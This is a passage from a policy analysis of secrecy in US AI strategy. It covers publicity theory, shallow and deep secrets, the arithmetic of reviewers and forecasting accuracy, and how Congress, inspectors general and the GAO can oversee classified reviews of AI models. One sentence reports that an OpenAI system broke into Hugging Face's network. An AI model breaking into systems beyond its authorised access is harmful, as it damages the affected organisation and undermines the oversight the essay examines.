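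This argument justifies keeping secret what people said during a discussion, but not the decision that followed or the fact that the discussion took place. Pozen points out that everyone knows the justices of the US Supreme Court discuss cases in private, and they still seem to deliberate well. In practice, officials use the argument to justify more secrecy than it supports. The British information commissioner observed that if ministers kept vetoing the release of Cabinet minutes, it was hard to see how the most significant ones would come out in less than 30 years.

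Secrecy may also save money, because officials who withhold a whole category of documents don't have to review each one. But vetting, guards and secure buildings cost money, so the net saving is uncertain.

### Publishing the rule and hiding the details

Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not survive being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives a police raid on the mafia as a counterexample. The mafiosi would hide if the police announced the date, but this does not make the raid unjust.

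The difficulty mostly disappears if the test applies to general rules. The police can't announce the date of a surprise raid, but they can announce that they carry out such raids, who approves them and what happens if they raid the wrong address. The political theorist Dennis Thompson used a similar idea to justify secrecy. A footnote in Mokrosinska's *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) summarises his justification as "second order publicity about first order secrecy". On this view, officials may hide the details if they are open about what kind of thing they are hiding and under which rules.

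Executive Order 14409 partly meets this standard. Trump disclosed that there is a classified test of hacking ability and named the official who sets the threshold. The unpublished framework does much worse, because it contains some of the rules that Thompson would want published.

Thompson accepted that some policies "require obscurity", because even a general announcement would ruin them. He gave no examples, so Pozen supplies two. One is a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign leader, where any hint would alert the target. The other is an outbreak of an unknown virus, which health officials might briefly keep secret while they find out whether it is dangerous. In both cases, Pozen adds, the people keeping the secret also decide what counts as a good outcome, and the public might prefer to take its own precautions against the virus.

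Thompson also thought that necessity could justify secrecy, and this argument is harder to limit. Gabriel Schoenfeld used it to defend the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, on the ground that self-preservation is the most fundamental business of democratic government. On this view, officials must account for their actions until the danger passes some threshold. Mokrosinska replies that when an unforeseen threat appears, officials will argue that the old threshold does not fit and lower it. AI lends itself to this process because developers release new models every few months, and each can do things that earlier ones could not.

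Her objection does not prove that any particular secret is unnecessary. She allows that a political community may look back on a secret and find no reason to regret it, as it might with other hard choices made in an emergency. In her terms, that would vindicate the officials, although it would not have justified their action beforehand. But a community can reach that conclusion only if it eventually learns what the officials did.

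### Shallow and deep secrets

Secrets also differ in how aware outsiders are that something is being hidden from them. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew this distinction in 1988. If a worker knows that her boss held a meeting about her performance, but not what anyone said, the discussion is a shallow secret, and she can ask about it or start looking for another job. If she doesn't know that the meeting took place, it is a deep secret, and she can't respond to it at all.

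Pozen applies the idea to governments and treats depth as a matter of degree. A secret is shallower if more people, and more kinds of people, know that something is hidden, and if they know more about it and find out earlier. The kinds of people can matter more than the number. A few Justice Department lawyers who hear of the CIA's assassination plot may do more to stop it than another hundred CIA officers, because the lawyers' main job is to enforce the law. Timing matters because people who hear of a plan after it has taken effect can't change it.

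By these measures, the annex to NSPM-11 is a fairly shallow secret. Trump announced it three months ahead, so critics had a summer to send suggestions, though they knew too little about its subject to make them specific. Biden's annex was a shallower secret in that his memorandum disclosed more about its contents, but a deeper one in that people heard of it only when it was apparently finished.

An announced annex can still contain a deep secret. Pozen discusses the American government's radiation experiments on human subjects during the Second World War. People knew that the military had secret projects, but hardly anyone could have guessed at these. Informed readers would expect the annex to tell agencies to watch foreign data centres. But if it exempts a domestic surveillance program from the public safeguards, few people would have thought to ask about that, and the announcement gave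 them no real warning.

The table applies Pozen's measures to some of the secrets described so far.

| Secret | What outsiders know | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for covered frontier models | That it exists, who sets it, and that it concerns hacking ability | Shallow |
| Framework for reviewing models | Its purpose, and an outline from leaks | Shallow |
| Annex to NSPM-11 | That Trump ordered it, and its general subject | Shallow, with room for deep secrets inside |
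| The military's "special initiatives" | That there are some, and how officials rank them | Shallow as a group, deep one by one |
| A president's unannounced departure from a published order | Nothing, since the public text stays the same | Deep |

Pozen argues that deep secrecy worsens nearly all the drawbacks of secrecy and adds few benefits. A researcher who has never heard that the NSA is testing models won't write to the agency about common mistakes in such tests, so officials lose her advice. Deep secrets may even leak more dramatically, because an unhappy insider has so few people to complain to. Pozen's example is Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who exposed the Bush administration's surveillance program with a phone call to the New York Times.

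He doesn't rule out deep secrets. He suggests they are less objectionable if officials have clear authority to act, they face a crisis, their aim is narrow and uncontroversial, disclosure would cause severe harm, and they afterwards admit what they did as fully and quickly as possible. A hunt for thieves who had stolen a dangerous AI model could meet these conditions, but a lasting rule on how agencies may use AI on the public could not.

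A secret's legitimacy may also depend on its depth. Mokrosinska (2018) argues that citizens can authorise decisions whose details they don't know, much as they can be bound by laws they think mistaken. But citizens must know and accept the rules under which officials decide, and must have ways to hold officials to account. Deep secrets fail this test because an instruction to leave a secret alone has authority only over people who have heard it. An AI annex whose existence is announced could pass. However, her argument concerns officials' right to decide, and officials who have that right can still make the wrong decision.

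In *Secrets and Leaks*, Sagar (2013) doubts that lawmakers and judges can hold executive officials to account, because they lack the relevant information and can't easily tell how much harm a disclosure would do. Manosevitz, who reviewed the book for the CIA's journal, notes that Sagar does credit Congress with investigating well once a leak has revealed a case. Sagar therefore accepts some leaks, though he calls them "bitter medicine".

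In another review of *Secrets and Leaks*, Aftergood (2014) lists five conditions that a justified leak must meet. The leak must reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, pose no disproportionate threat to public safety, disclose no more than necessary, and come from someone who acts openly. Sagar relaxes the last condition for gross wrongdoing.

Sagar's condition about abuse excludes most of the errors that matter in AI strategy, because they are honest mistakes rather than misconduct. An official who sets the hacking threshold too high in good faith has not committed an abuse. If a colleague notices the mistake and her superiors ignore her, she still could not justify a leak on Sagar's terms.

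### How the number of reviewers affects the errors they catch

Secrecy can also damage the security it is supposed to protect, partly because fewer people check a secret plan. Pozen cites the philosopher Sissela Bok on "self-defeating military secrecy" and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's conclusion that Cold War secrecy kept the American government from assessing its enemy accurately.

Suppose a plan contains a flaw, and each reviewer independently has a probability p of finding it. The chance that all n reviewers miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 10 percent, five reviewers have about a 41 percent chance of catching the flaw, and 50 reviewers have about a 99.5 percent chance.

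Real reviewers are not independent. People who trained at the same agency may all assume, for example, that an attacker gets only one attempt. If there is a 50 percent chance that all the reviewers share a blind spot that hides a flaw, the chance that any of them finds it is halved.

| Reviewers | Chance of catching the flaw if independent | With a 50% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
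| 5 | 41% | 20% |
| 20 | 88% | 44% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 50% |

These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured p for AI strategies. But they show why adding reviewers of the same kind soon stops helping. An agency with 50 such reviewers that recruited 50 more would still have about a 50 percent chance of catching the flaw. If it instead added five people from elsewhere without that blind spot, the chance would rise to about 70 percent. Pozen reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic, arguing that the circle of people who know a secret doesn't always have to be large but should be diverse.

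The same formula supports the case for secrecy. If each reader has a 1 percent chance of leaking the plan, the chance of a leak is about 5 percent with five readers and 40 percent with 50. If a leak would make the plan worthless, an agency could reasonably settle for a few readers. It could also show different experts different parts of the plan, or publish the general assumptions and keep the rest secret.

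An outsider who can't read the plan will find fewer flaws than someone who can, but there are more outsiders. If each has a 1 percent chance of spotting the flaw from public information, about 52 of them do as well as five people who have read the plan. Outsiders can do serious work of this kind when enough information is public. Foreign Policy gives the example of Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja at Stanford University, who in 2005 published an analysis of how well a US fingerprint identification program worked.

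There is some evidence that a second group of officials finds mistakes the first group missed. Aftergood reports that between 1996 and 2012 the interagency panel that hears classification appeals overturned agencies' decisions completely in 27 percent of its cases and partly in another 41 percent. The rate would probably be lower across all classified documents, because people tend to appeal the decisions that look weakest. The panel was also judging classification markings, and a wrong marking may be easier to spot than a flaw in a military plan.

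### How a secret label affects readers

People who read secret documents may trust them too much. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on judgments about American foreign policy. In one, people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In another, they rated documents supposedly from the State Department and the National Security Council as higher quality when the documents were secret.

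In *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, published in The New York Times, the researchers described one experiment that used two real policy papers from 1995 on whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. Both papers had been released under the Freedom of Information Act, so the researchers could label them as secret or public without changing the text. People tended to think a decision was wiser and better reasoned if the information behind it was labeled secret.

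These readers had the documents in front of them and could have judged the contents. A reader with nothing else to go on might sensibly take the label as a sign of quality, since governments do guard some of their best information. But the label is weak evidence, because officials usually copy markings from older documents without making a new decision.

The experiments show that a label can change people's judgment, but not how much this matters inside government. Professionals who handle secret papers every day might be less impressed by them. A writer in War on the Rocks suspects the opposite, and argues that intelligence analysts now act as if their work is relevant more because of its secrets than its reasoning. This is an opinion, but an agency could test it cheaply by giving two groups of its analysts the same paper on foreign AI with different markings.

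Hints of secret information may also persuade the public. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) uses two nationally representative survey experiments to argue that remarks by unnamed officials can raise support for military force, because people infer that the policy will succeed. Saying that a model has "passed a classified test" might reassure people similarly, though the experiments did not cover AI.

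Secrecy probably puts critics of AI strategy at a disadvantage. If a professor cites public benchmarks and an official cites a classified assessment, a member of Congress may give the official's evidence more weight before comparing the two.

### Whether outsiders can out-predict analysts with secrets

If secret information greatly improves judgment, people who have it should make better predictions than people who don't. Researchers have compared the two groups, usually with the Brier score, which measures how far a forecast was from the truth, so lower scores are better. For a yes-or-no question, the score is (f − o)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

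Researchers like the score because it rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70 percent chance expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if she gives that number. If she exaggerates and gives 90 percent, she expects a worse score of 0.25.

A popular claim is that "superforecasters" beat intelligence analysts with classified access by about 30 percent. Superforecasters were the most accurate of the thousands of public volunteers who predicted world events for the Good Judgment Project. The evidence comes from a 2015 paper by Goldstein and colleagues, which compared the volunteers' forecasts with those of a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. Analysts in that market traded shares in possible events, and the price served as a forecast. The best method for combining the volunteers' forecasts scored 0.15, about 35 percent lower than the analysts' market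 at 0.23 (lower scores are better).

The figure is therefore roughly right, but the claim attached to it is wrong. Oliver points out in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that the paper was not about superforecasters. The winning method used selected forecasts from a pool of thousands of volunteers, only a fraction of whom were superforecasters. He also corrects the number of questions from 193, the figure in some accounts, to 139.

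The two groups also combined their forecasts differently. The wiki entry *Good Judgment Project* calls the popular claim a misconception and attributes part of the gap to the volunteers' better method. Their forecasts were combined in a weighted average, while the analysts used a prediction market that apparently saw little trading. When the volunteers used a prediction market too, they did about as well as the analysts.

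A 35 percent lower score doesn't mean 35 percent more correct answers. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 60 percent chance has a score 36 percent lower than one who gave it 50 percent. This is a useful improvement over many questions, but few ministers would notice the difference on a single question.

The analysts' market had no clear advantage over the volunteers' market, even though only the analysts could use classified information. That information may have added little on these questions, or it may have helped, but the analysts traded in spare moments while the volunteers worked hard. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

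A later study by Stastny and Lehner (2018) is sometimes cited in the same argument, but it can't show whether people without access to secrets do better, because both sides it compared had access. They compared the analysts' market with the intelligence agencies' written reports on 99 questions, and concluded that the market's probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to the truth. Mandel (2019), in the commentary *Too soon to tell*, notes that the market ran on a classified network open only to government intelligence analysts.

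Mandel also doubts the result itself. The reports rarely gave numbers, so Stastny and Lehner asked five analysts to read them and estimate the probabilities the reports implied. Each analyst first gave their own forecast on the same question. Mandel recalculated the scores from the study's data.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Analysts' market | 0.188 |
| The five analysts' own forecasts before reading the report | 0.194 |
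| Their estimate of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| The same estimate, updated for later events | 0.238 |
| Their own forecasts after reading | 0.150 |

The five analysts, working alone, did about as well as the market, but their scores got worse when they had to guess what a report meant. The reports may therefore look inaccurate partly because phrases such as "cannot rule out" are hard to turn into percentages. The analysts' own opinions also seem to have influenced their readings, since the two had a correlation of 0.52. Analysts who were better forecasters themselves made the reports look more accurate.

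The last figure in the table calls for caution. Mandel describes it as only marginally better than the market's, and the variation he reports for those scores is nearly the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. Variation that large would mean that almost all the analysts' forecasts were 0 or 100 percent, which may point to an error in the data.

Mandel wants the intelligence agencies to give markets a fairer trial, in which some analysts answer a set of questions by conventional methods while others trade on the same questions. Agencies may be slow to act even on good results. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) found that between 2010 and 2020 American intelligence agencies sponsored both the market and an algorithm for combining forecasts, but struggled to work such methods into their analysis.

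### What carries over to AI strategy

The forecasting studies suggest that capable people without access to classified information can sometimes match those who have it on well-defined questions about world events. Forecasting accuracy is much harder to measure in AI strategy, because the important outcomes are rare and slow to appear.

Suppose the true chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted cyberattack is 10 percent a year. One forecaster says 10 percent every year and another says 2 percent. There is about a 35 percent chance that no such attack happens in ten years. If none does, the forecaster who said 2 percent will have the better score, despite being wrong about the risk. Luck would matter much less with a hundred separate questions, but a government can't run a hundred AI strategies.

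A strategy can also change the events that officials predicted when they wrote it. If they delay a model because they expect criminals to misuse it, and no misuse follows, they may have prevented an attack or delayed a harmless model. Nobody can tell whether the forecast was right, because nobody sees what would have happened without the delay.

Some parts of a strategy can be checked quickly. Officials could forecast whether an open model will pass a given score on a public hacking benchmark within six months, or how many months a Chinese developer will be behind the best American one next summer. Outsiders could forecast the same things, and both groups would soon have a record. They could even make sealed predictions on questions too sensitive to discuss now. A good record would be some evidence of judgment, though a person who predicts benchmark scores well may still misjudge how a foreign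 government will react to them.

Classified access probably helps most when the answer depends on a single hidden fact, such as whether a foreign agency has already stolen a particular model. Outsiders could not work that out from public benchmarks. Classified access should help much less in predicting how fast hacking ability will spread to open models, because anyone can download those models and run many of the tests.

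Many flaws in a strategy can be identified without forecasting. For example, a secret hacking test is badly designed if it wrongly allows only one attempt at each task. An outsider who pointed this out would not need a record of accurate predictions, and the agency could check her objection within days by rerunning the test with more attempts.

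## Challenge from Congress, auditors and official watchdogs

Congress is independent of the president, and some of its committees have a legal right to be told about secret programs. These rights were designed to cover spying and weapons, and they are poorly suited to White House policy on AI companies.

### How a secret program reaches Congress

Under the National Security Act of 1947, as amended, the president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. For the most sensitive covert actions, the president may tell just eight members: the leaders of both parties in each house and the senior member from each party on the two committees. The defence secretary reports secret military programs to the armed services committees and the defence appropriations subcommittees, and can limit reporting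 on some programs to the panels' senior members.

None of these routes fully covers the review process in Executive Order 14409. The NSA answers to the intelligence and armed services committees, but the Treasury, CISA and CAISI answer to other committees. Officials could also argue that rules for releasing commercial models are not an intelligence activity, so no committee has an automatic right to see them. Each committee might then see only its own agency's part of the process.

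Congressional committees have trouble overseeing even established programs. The Senate Intelligence Committee complains in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) that "siloes" between military and intelligence space programs impede its oversight. The committee values one-time read-ins, which let a person learn about a single program, and wants a yearly briefing that includes all the compartmented information. Military AI may need the same arrangement, since the armed forces and the intelligence agencies both use it.

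Members of Congress do not need clearances, because their elected office makes them eligible to see classified material. They usually read it in a secure room and leave any notes there. Their aides must have both a clearance and a need to know, and many aides in members' personal offices cannot see compartmented material. Members therefore rely heavily on a small committee staff or have no staff help at all.

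Senator Jay Rockefeller ran into this limit in 2003, after a briefing on the Bush administration's secret surveillance program. He told Vice President Dick Cheney in a handwritten letter that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and, without staff to consult, could not fully evaluate the program. A senator who had to read the NSA's threshold for AI models without staff would have the same difficulty. Congress closed its technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995.

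Members of Congress who find a mistake can say little about it in public. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings, and Senator Mike Gravel used that protection in 1971 to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But their colleagues can punish them and cut off their access to classified information. The Senate Intelligence Committee may also vote to disclose a secret, and if the president objects, the full Senate decides. Few members would try to disclose a secret over a technical flaw in a test.

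Most members of Congress who object to a classified policy give vague warnings rather than disclose it. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden told the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, but he couldn't explain the interpretation. Outsiders learned only in 2013, from Edward Snowden's leaks, that agencies had used that interpretation to collect telephone records in bulk.

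### Secret annexes, money and subpoenas

Any senator may read the classified annex to the 2027 intelligence bill, subject to the Senate Intelligence Committee's rules, and the appropriations committees and the president also receive it. Only the spending schedule in such an annex is law, but the committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for 2026 says the executive branch "shall comply with" the directions in the committee's report.

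A congressional committee could secretly direct an agency to correct a classified mistake, for example by telling the NSA to give each model 20 attempts at a hacking task. An agency that ignored the direction might not break the law, but it would risk its next budget. Outsiders would not know whether the committee had given the right instruction.

Outsiders cannot always see what a committee rejects. In May 2026 Wyden tried to offer two amendments to the annex in the Senate Intelligence Committee. Chairman Tom Cotton ruled that they had missed the deadline, and the committee's Republicans defeated Wyden's appeal by 9 votes to 8. The committee published the vote but not the subject of the amendments.

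Congress can also hold back money until officials hand over records. The defence act for 2026 withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until his department gave the defence committees unedited videos of its strikes on suspected drug boats. A similar clause could hold back part of the national cyber director's budget until Congress receives the framework for reviewing AI models.

Challenge from Congress works best when members know what they are paying for. According to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), the House Intelligence Committee complained that a significant amount of intelligence funding does not appear in the budget papers that agencies send it. Only one part of the intelligence community has achieved a clean financial audit, although every part has had to produce audited accounts since 2014. The House bill would "significantly"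 increase spending on frontier AI models, but its public text gives no figure.

A committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Officials may resist by claiming executive privilege, the president's right to keep some internal communications confidential. Enforcement is slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019 but did not hear from him until June 2021. An AI company might release several generations of models in that time.

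The companies that commented on a draft of the framework may be a faster source. A committee could subpoena their copies and their suggested changes. If the text was classified, the companies would have to deliver it securely, but the committee could still compare it with the final version. Members already question companies directly. Senators from both parties questioned OpenAI after one of its systems broke into the network of the AI company Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that the House Homeland Security Committee heard from Jack Clark of Anthropic in private.

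### What lawmakers asked for in 2026

The five Democratic senators who asked for the White House's criteria in August sent nine questions, published as Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The questions included which officials decide that a model is too risky, whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking, how a company can rebut a finding, and how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from a dangerous capability. The senators also asked how officials keep records when they informally demand that a company change a model.

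Most of these questions concern procedure, so officials could have answered them without revealing any test tasks. The Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic relied on power delegated by Congress, and the senators also argued on constitutional grounds that the executive must keep Congress fully informed when it uses such power.

Three of the five sit on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Mark Warner is its vice chairman (Office of Senator Warner, 2026), and Mark Kelly is a member. Kirsten Gillibrand, who led the letter, also sits on the armed services committee, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). These three are among the senators best placed to learn about a secret AI program, yet they were asking which agencies were in charge of it. They may have known part of the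 answer and wanted a version they could discuss publicly.

Republicans on the committee also had to write letters. Budd cited a newspaper article as his source for the order that CAISI stop publishing. In September Todd Young asked Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, for formal National Security Council talks with AI developers and cyber experts, according to Semafor's *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (2026). Mike Rounds joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in urging a comprehensive approach to AI safety. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI* identifies the main recipient of their letter as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also chairs a White House task force on superintelligence.

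The Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal made the most detailed demand for documents in October. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that they wanted answers about the industry's influence on the text. According to *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策* (李丹, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, they said the national cyber director's office had drafted a plan in May for a compulsory 60-day government evaluation, followed by 75 days of testing with selected users. The plan would have let the government block a model it considered unacceptably risky.

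The senators, relying on press reports, wrote that officials made the plan voluntary and narrower after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI then reportedly took concerns to Trump, and the testing window shrank from 90 days to 30. The companies may have had good reasons to object. A tester might learn nearly everything useful in 30 days, and a long delay could leave defenders without a model that finds software flaws. Without seeing the drafts, outsiders can't tell whether officials shortened the window because of evidence or pressure.

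Warren and Blumenthal asked for the successive drafts, records of contacts with companies, and a 31-item questionnaire that the cyber director's office had reportedly sent to industry, along with the replies. They also asked whether officials had consulted academics, independent evaluators or critical infrastructure operators, which benchmarks the tests use, and what happens when a model fails. They set a deadline of October 19.

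The administration gave the finished framework to companies the day after the August letter's date. There appears to be no public report that it answered the letter or briefed the senators who signed it, and no public reply to Warren and Blumenthal.

The administration had little legal reason to reply. In 2017 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that individual members of Congress, including senior members of the minority party, have no authority to conduct oversight unless their house or a committee delegates it to them. On that view, a letter from five senators in the minority is only a request for information.

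### What changes in January 2027

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, so many of the senators who wrote letters will be able to act through committees. Warner is in line to lead the intelligence committee and Warren the banking committee. In June 2026 Warren had to ask the banking committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, to call Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick to a hearing on AI policy (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). As chair, she could schedule that hearing herself and, with the majority's support, subpoena a witness who refuses to come.

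Officials will find it harder to ignore the August questions when a committee chair requires them to answer under oath. They could answer the procedural questions in public and discuss the threshold in a closed session. But Trump can still claim executive privilege, and he can veto a bill that orders publication. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses.

A new majority also won't bring engineers with it. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal House group launched in November, may help a little because it plans to have outside experts brief members. Seven of its 26 founders are Republicans, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). A caucus has no subpoena power or special access to secrets, so its experts will mostly have to teach members what to ask.

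Congress could also make some disclosures compulsory before then. The Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 contains several reporting duties on AI.

| Subject | What officials would have to do |
|---|---|
| New uses of AI | Report any "novel" use to the intelligence committees before an agency deploys it |
| Lethal targeting | Review how agencies use AI in targeting, report the results and issue policies to reduce the risks |
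| Software flaws | Evaluate whether the government's process for handling vulnerabilities works for AI |
| AI exports | Send the president and the committees a risk analysis at least 90 days before Commerce grants a licence |

The duty to report "novel" uses would help most in correcting mistakes, because members would hear of a use while an agency could still change it. But the Senate Intelligence Committee does not define "novel" in its public explanation, so an agency that replaced an old model with a far more capable one for the same job might decide it had nothing to report. None of the AI sections, as the committee summarises them, mentions the framework or the annex to NSPM-11.

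A written duty to report can greatly affect what Congress learns. Cotton and four other Republicans complain that Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, did not tell Congress about changes in intelligence support during the war in Gaza, while the defence secretary did report paused weapons shipments to Israel. They explain that Congress had never applied the notice rules for military aid to her office.

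Congress could also legislate through the defence bill, to which it often attaches the intelligence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate proposal under which the defence secretary would set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse.

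### Inspectors general

An inspector general investigates an agency from within and reports to both its head and Congress. The Defense Department, the NSA and the intelligence community as a whole each have one. By law, inspectors general can see almost all of their agency's records, which is more access than most members of Congress have. But the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence can stop an inquiry to protect national security, as long as they tell Congress.

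Inspectors general have become less independent. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and the reasons that the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that he had acted unlawfully but did not reinstate them. An inspector general who considers criticising an AI project the White House favours now has to take the risk of dismissal into account.

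The House intelligence bill would give the intelligence community's inspector general, Christopher Fox, the same law enforcement powers as inspectors general in cabinet departments. Fox argues that such powers would have exposed earlier intelligence abuses sooner. They would help him investigate a contractor who fakes test results, but would do little about an honest mistake in a hacking test, which calls for someone who understands the test.

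An employee who notices such a mistake can take it to an inspector general and, through that office, to the intelligence committees. The law on intelligence whistleblowers covers lawbreaking and a serious "deficiency" in a classified program, but not differences of opinion about public policy. A complaint about a test that gives each model one attempt could be treated as either. The Senate bill would require inspectors general to tell whistleblowers within seven days how to contact the committees securely. The committee voted 9 to 8 to reject a further whistleblowing amendment by Wyden.

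### The Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has more technical staff than the other watchdogs, including engineers and data scientists on a science and technology team. The president cannot dismiss its head, the comptroller general, who serves a single 15-year term. The GAO's October 2026 audit of military AI, which found the Pentagon's responsible AI division mostly unstaffed, gave outsiders facts they could not have collected themselves.

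The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has good access to the Defense Department but poor access to the intelligence agencies. Under a 2011 directive, intelligence agencies are to cooperate with GAO in general but keep their core intelligence work out of its audits. The NSA could describe its tests of commercial AI models as core intelligence work, though they look more like product testing.

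Congress can challenge this limit by ordering an audit itself. In its report on the 2027 bill, the Senate Intelligence Committee directs the comptroller general to audit an intelligence office that helps vet Chinese applicants for student and research visas. It also tells the director of national intelligence to carry out GAO's recommendations on unreliable data about security clearances. A committee could probably order a similar audit of how agencies test AI models.

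GAO can only recommend changes, but it follows up on its recommendations and usually publishes at least a summary, so Congress and outsiders can see whether an agency has acted.

### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examines whether the government's work against terrorism respects privacy and civil liberties. It has five seats, and its members and staff can read classified files. The board could review an AI system that searches Americans' messages for terrorist plots, but not the threshold for hacking ability.

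In 2014, after Snowden's leaks, the board examined the bulk collection of telephone records and found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. Critics without clearances could argue that the program was illegal, but they couldn't have checked whether it was useful. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left one member. The board needs three for a quorum, and without a quorum it can't formally adopt a report or start a new project.

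### Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee

Britain gives most of this work to one committee of nine members of Parliament, drawn from both houses. The Justice and Security Act 2013 lets it examine MI5, MI6 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, along with some intelligence work elsewhere in government. Ministers can refuse it information in some cases. The prime minister nominates its members, can remove sensitive material from its reports, and decides when a report is ready to publish. Boris Johnson received the committee's report on Russia in October 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election.

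AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is not on the agreed list of organisations that the Intelligence and Security Committee oversees. The committee can ask GCHQ about any work it does with AISI, but has no clear right to see AISI's own secret test results. It has complained for years that ministers move security work into ordinary departments without extending its remit to cover that work. Parliament's science committee can question AISI's leaders but has no routine access to classified material.

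In 2025 the committee also complained publicly that its staff were too few and belonged to the Cabinet Office, part of which it oversees. By 2023 it had not met a prime minister for almost nine years. Unlike American committees, the British committee cannot hire its own staff or withhold money.

### How the bodies score

The table rates each body on the four things that an effective challenger needs. The ratings are judgements about secret AI strategy in particular.

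| Body | Access | Technical competence | Independence | Power to change a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Good for spying and weapons, patchy for White House AI policy | Weak | Strong, but weaker when the president's party is in control | Strong |
| Individual members in the minority | Weak outside their committees | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Inspectors general | Strong within their agencies | Varies | Weaker since 2025 | Moderate |
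| GAO | Good for the military, weak for intelligence | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Privacy board | Strong on terrorism, none on hacking tests | Moderate | Weak since 2025 | Weak without a quorum |
| British committee | Good for the spy agencies, weak for AISI | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |

A congressional committee could send GAO's engineers to find out how many attempts the NSA gives each model, and withhold some of the NSA's money until its director replies to their findings. Someone would first have to tell the committee that the number of attempts matters. A university researcher could do that in a public hearing, but the committee could not show her the NSA's test unless the executive branch agreed to give her a security clearance.

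## Challenge from outside experts with security clearances

An agency could give the researcher a clearance and show her the test. Governments have let outside reviewers into secret programs for decades, and the records of some Cold War cases are now largely public. Reviewers found serious faults in the American nuclear war plan, and officials took about 30 years to correct some of them. In other cases, the outsiders who reviewed American intelligence on the Soviet Union made serious mistakes of their own.

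### The science adviser's review of 1960

In 1960 the Strategic Air Command, which ran the air force's nuclear bombers and missiles, led the writing of the first war plan to combine all of America's long-range nuclear forces. The navy feared that the air force would use the plan to justify buying more weapons. George Rathjens worked for George Kistiakowsky, the White House science adviser. In American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with George Rathjens* (1986), Rathjens recalled that the head of the navy helped arrange an inspection. President Eisenhower gave Kistiakowsky written instructions to carry it out.

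Kistiakowsky first sent Rathjens to SAC's headquarters in Omaha for a couple of days, then went himself with Rathjens and Herbert Scoville of the CIA. All three worked for the government, but none reported to SAC. Between November 3 and 5 the planners briefed them on how they chose targets, assigned weapons and used computers.

The planners stressed that their computer calculations were objective. Kistiakowsky replied in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* that the calculations were of "very secondary importance" because so many steps relied on judgement. In two important parts of the plan, staff had worked out an answer by machine and then redone it by hand. He also warned that the planners would later apply the same methods to the smaller force that might survive a Soviet surprise attack. If they assigned those weapons inefficiently, they would underestimate the damage the force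 could do, and would seem to have evidence that the country needed more weapons.

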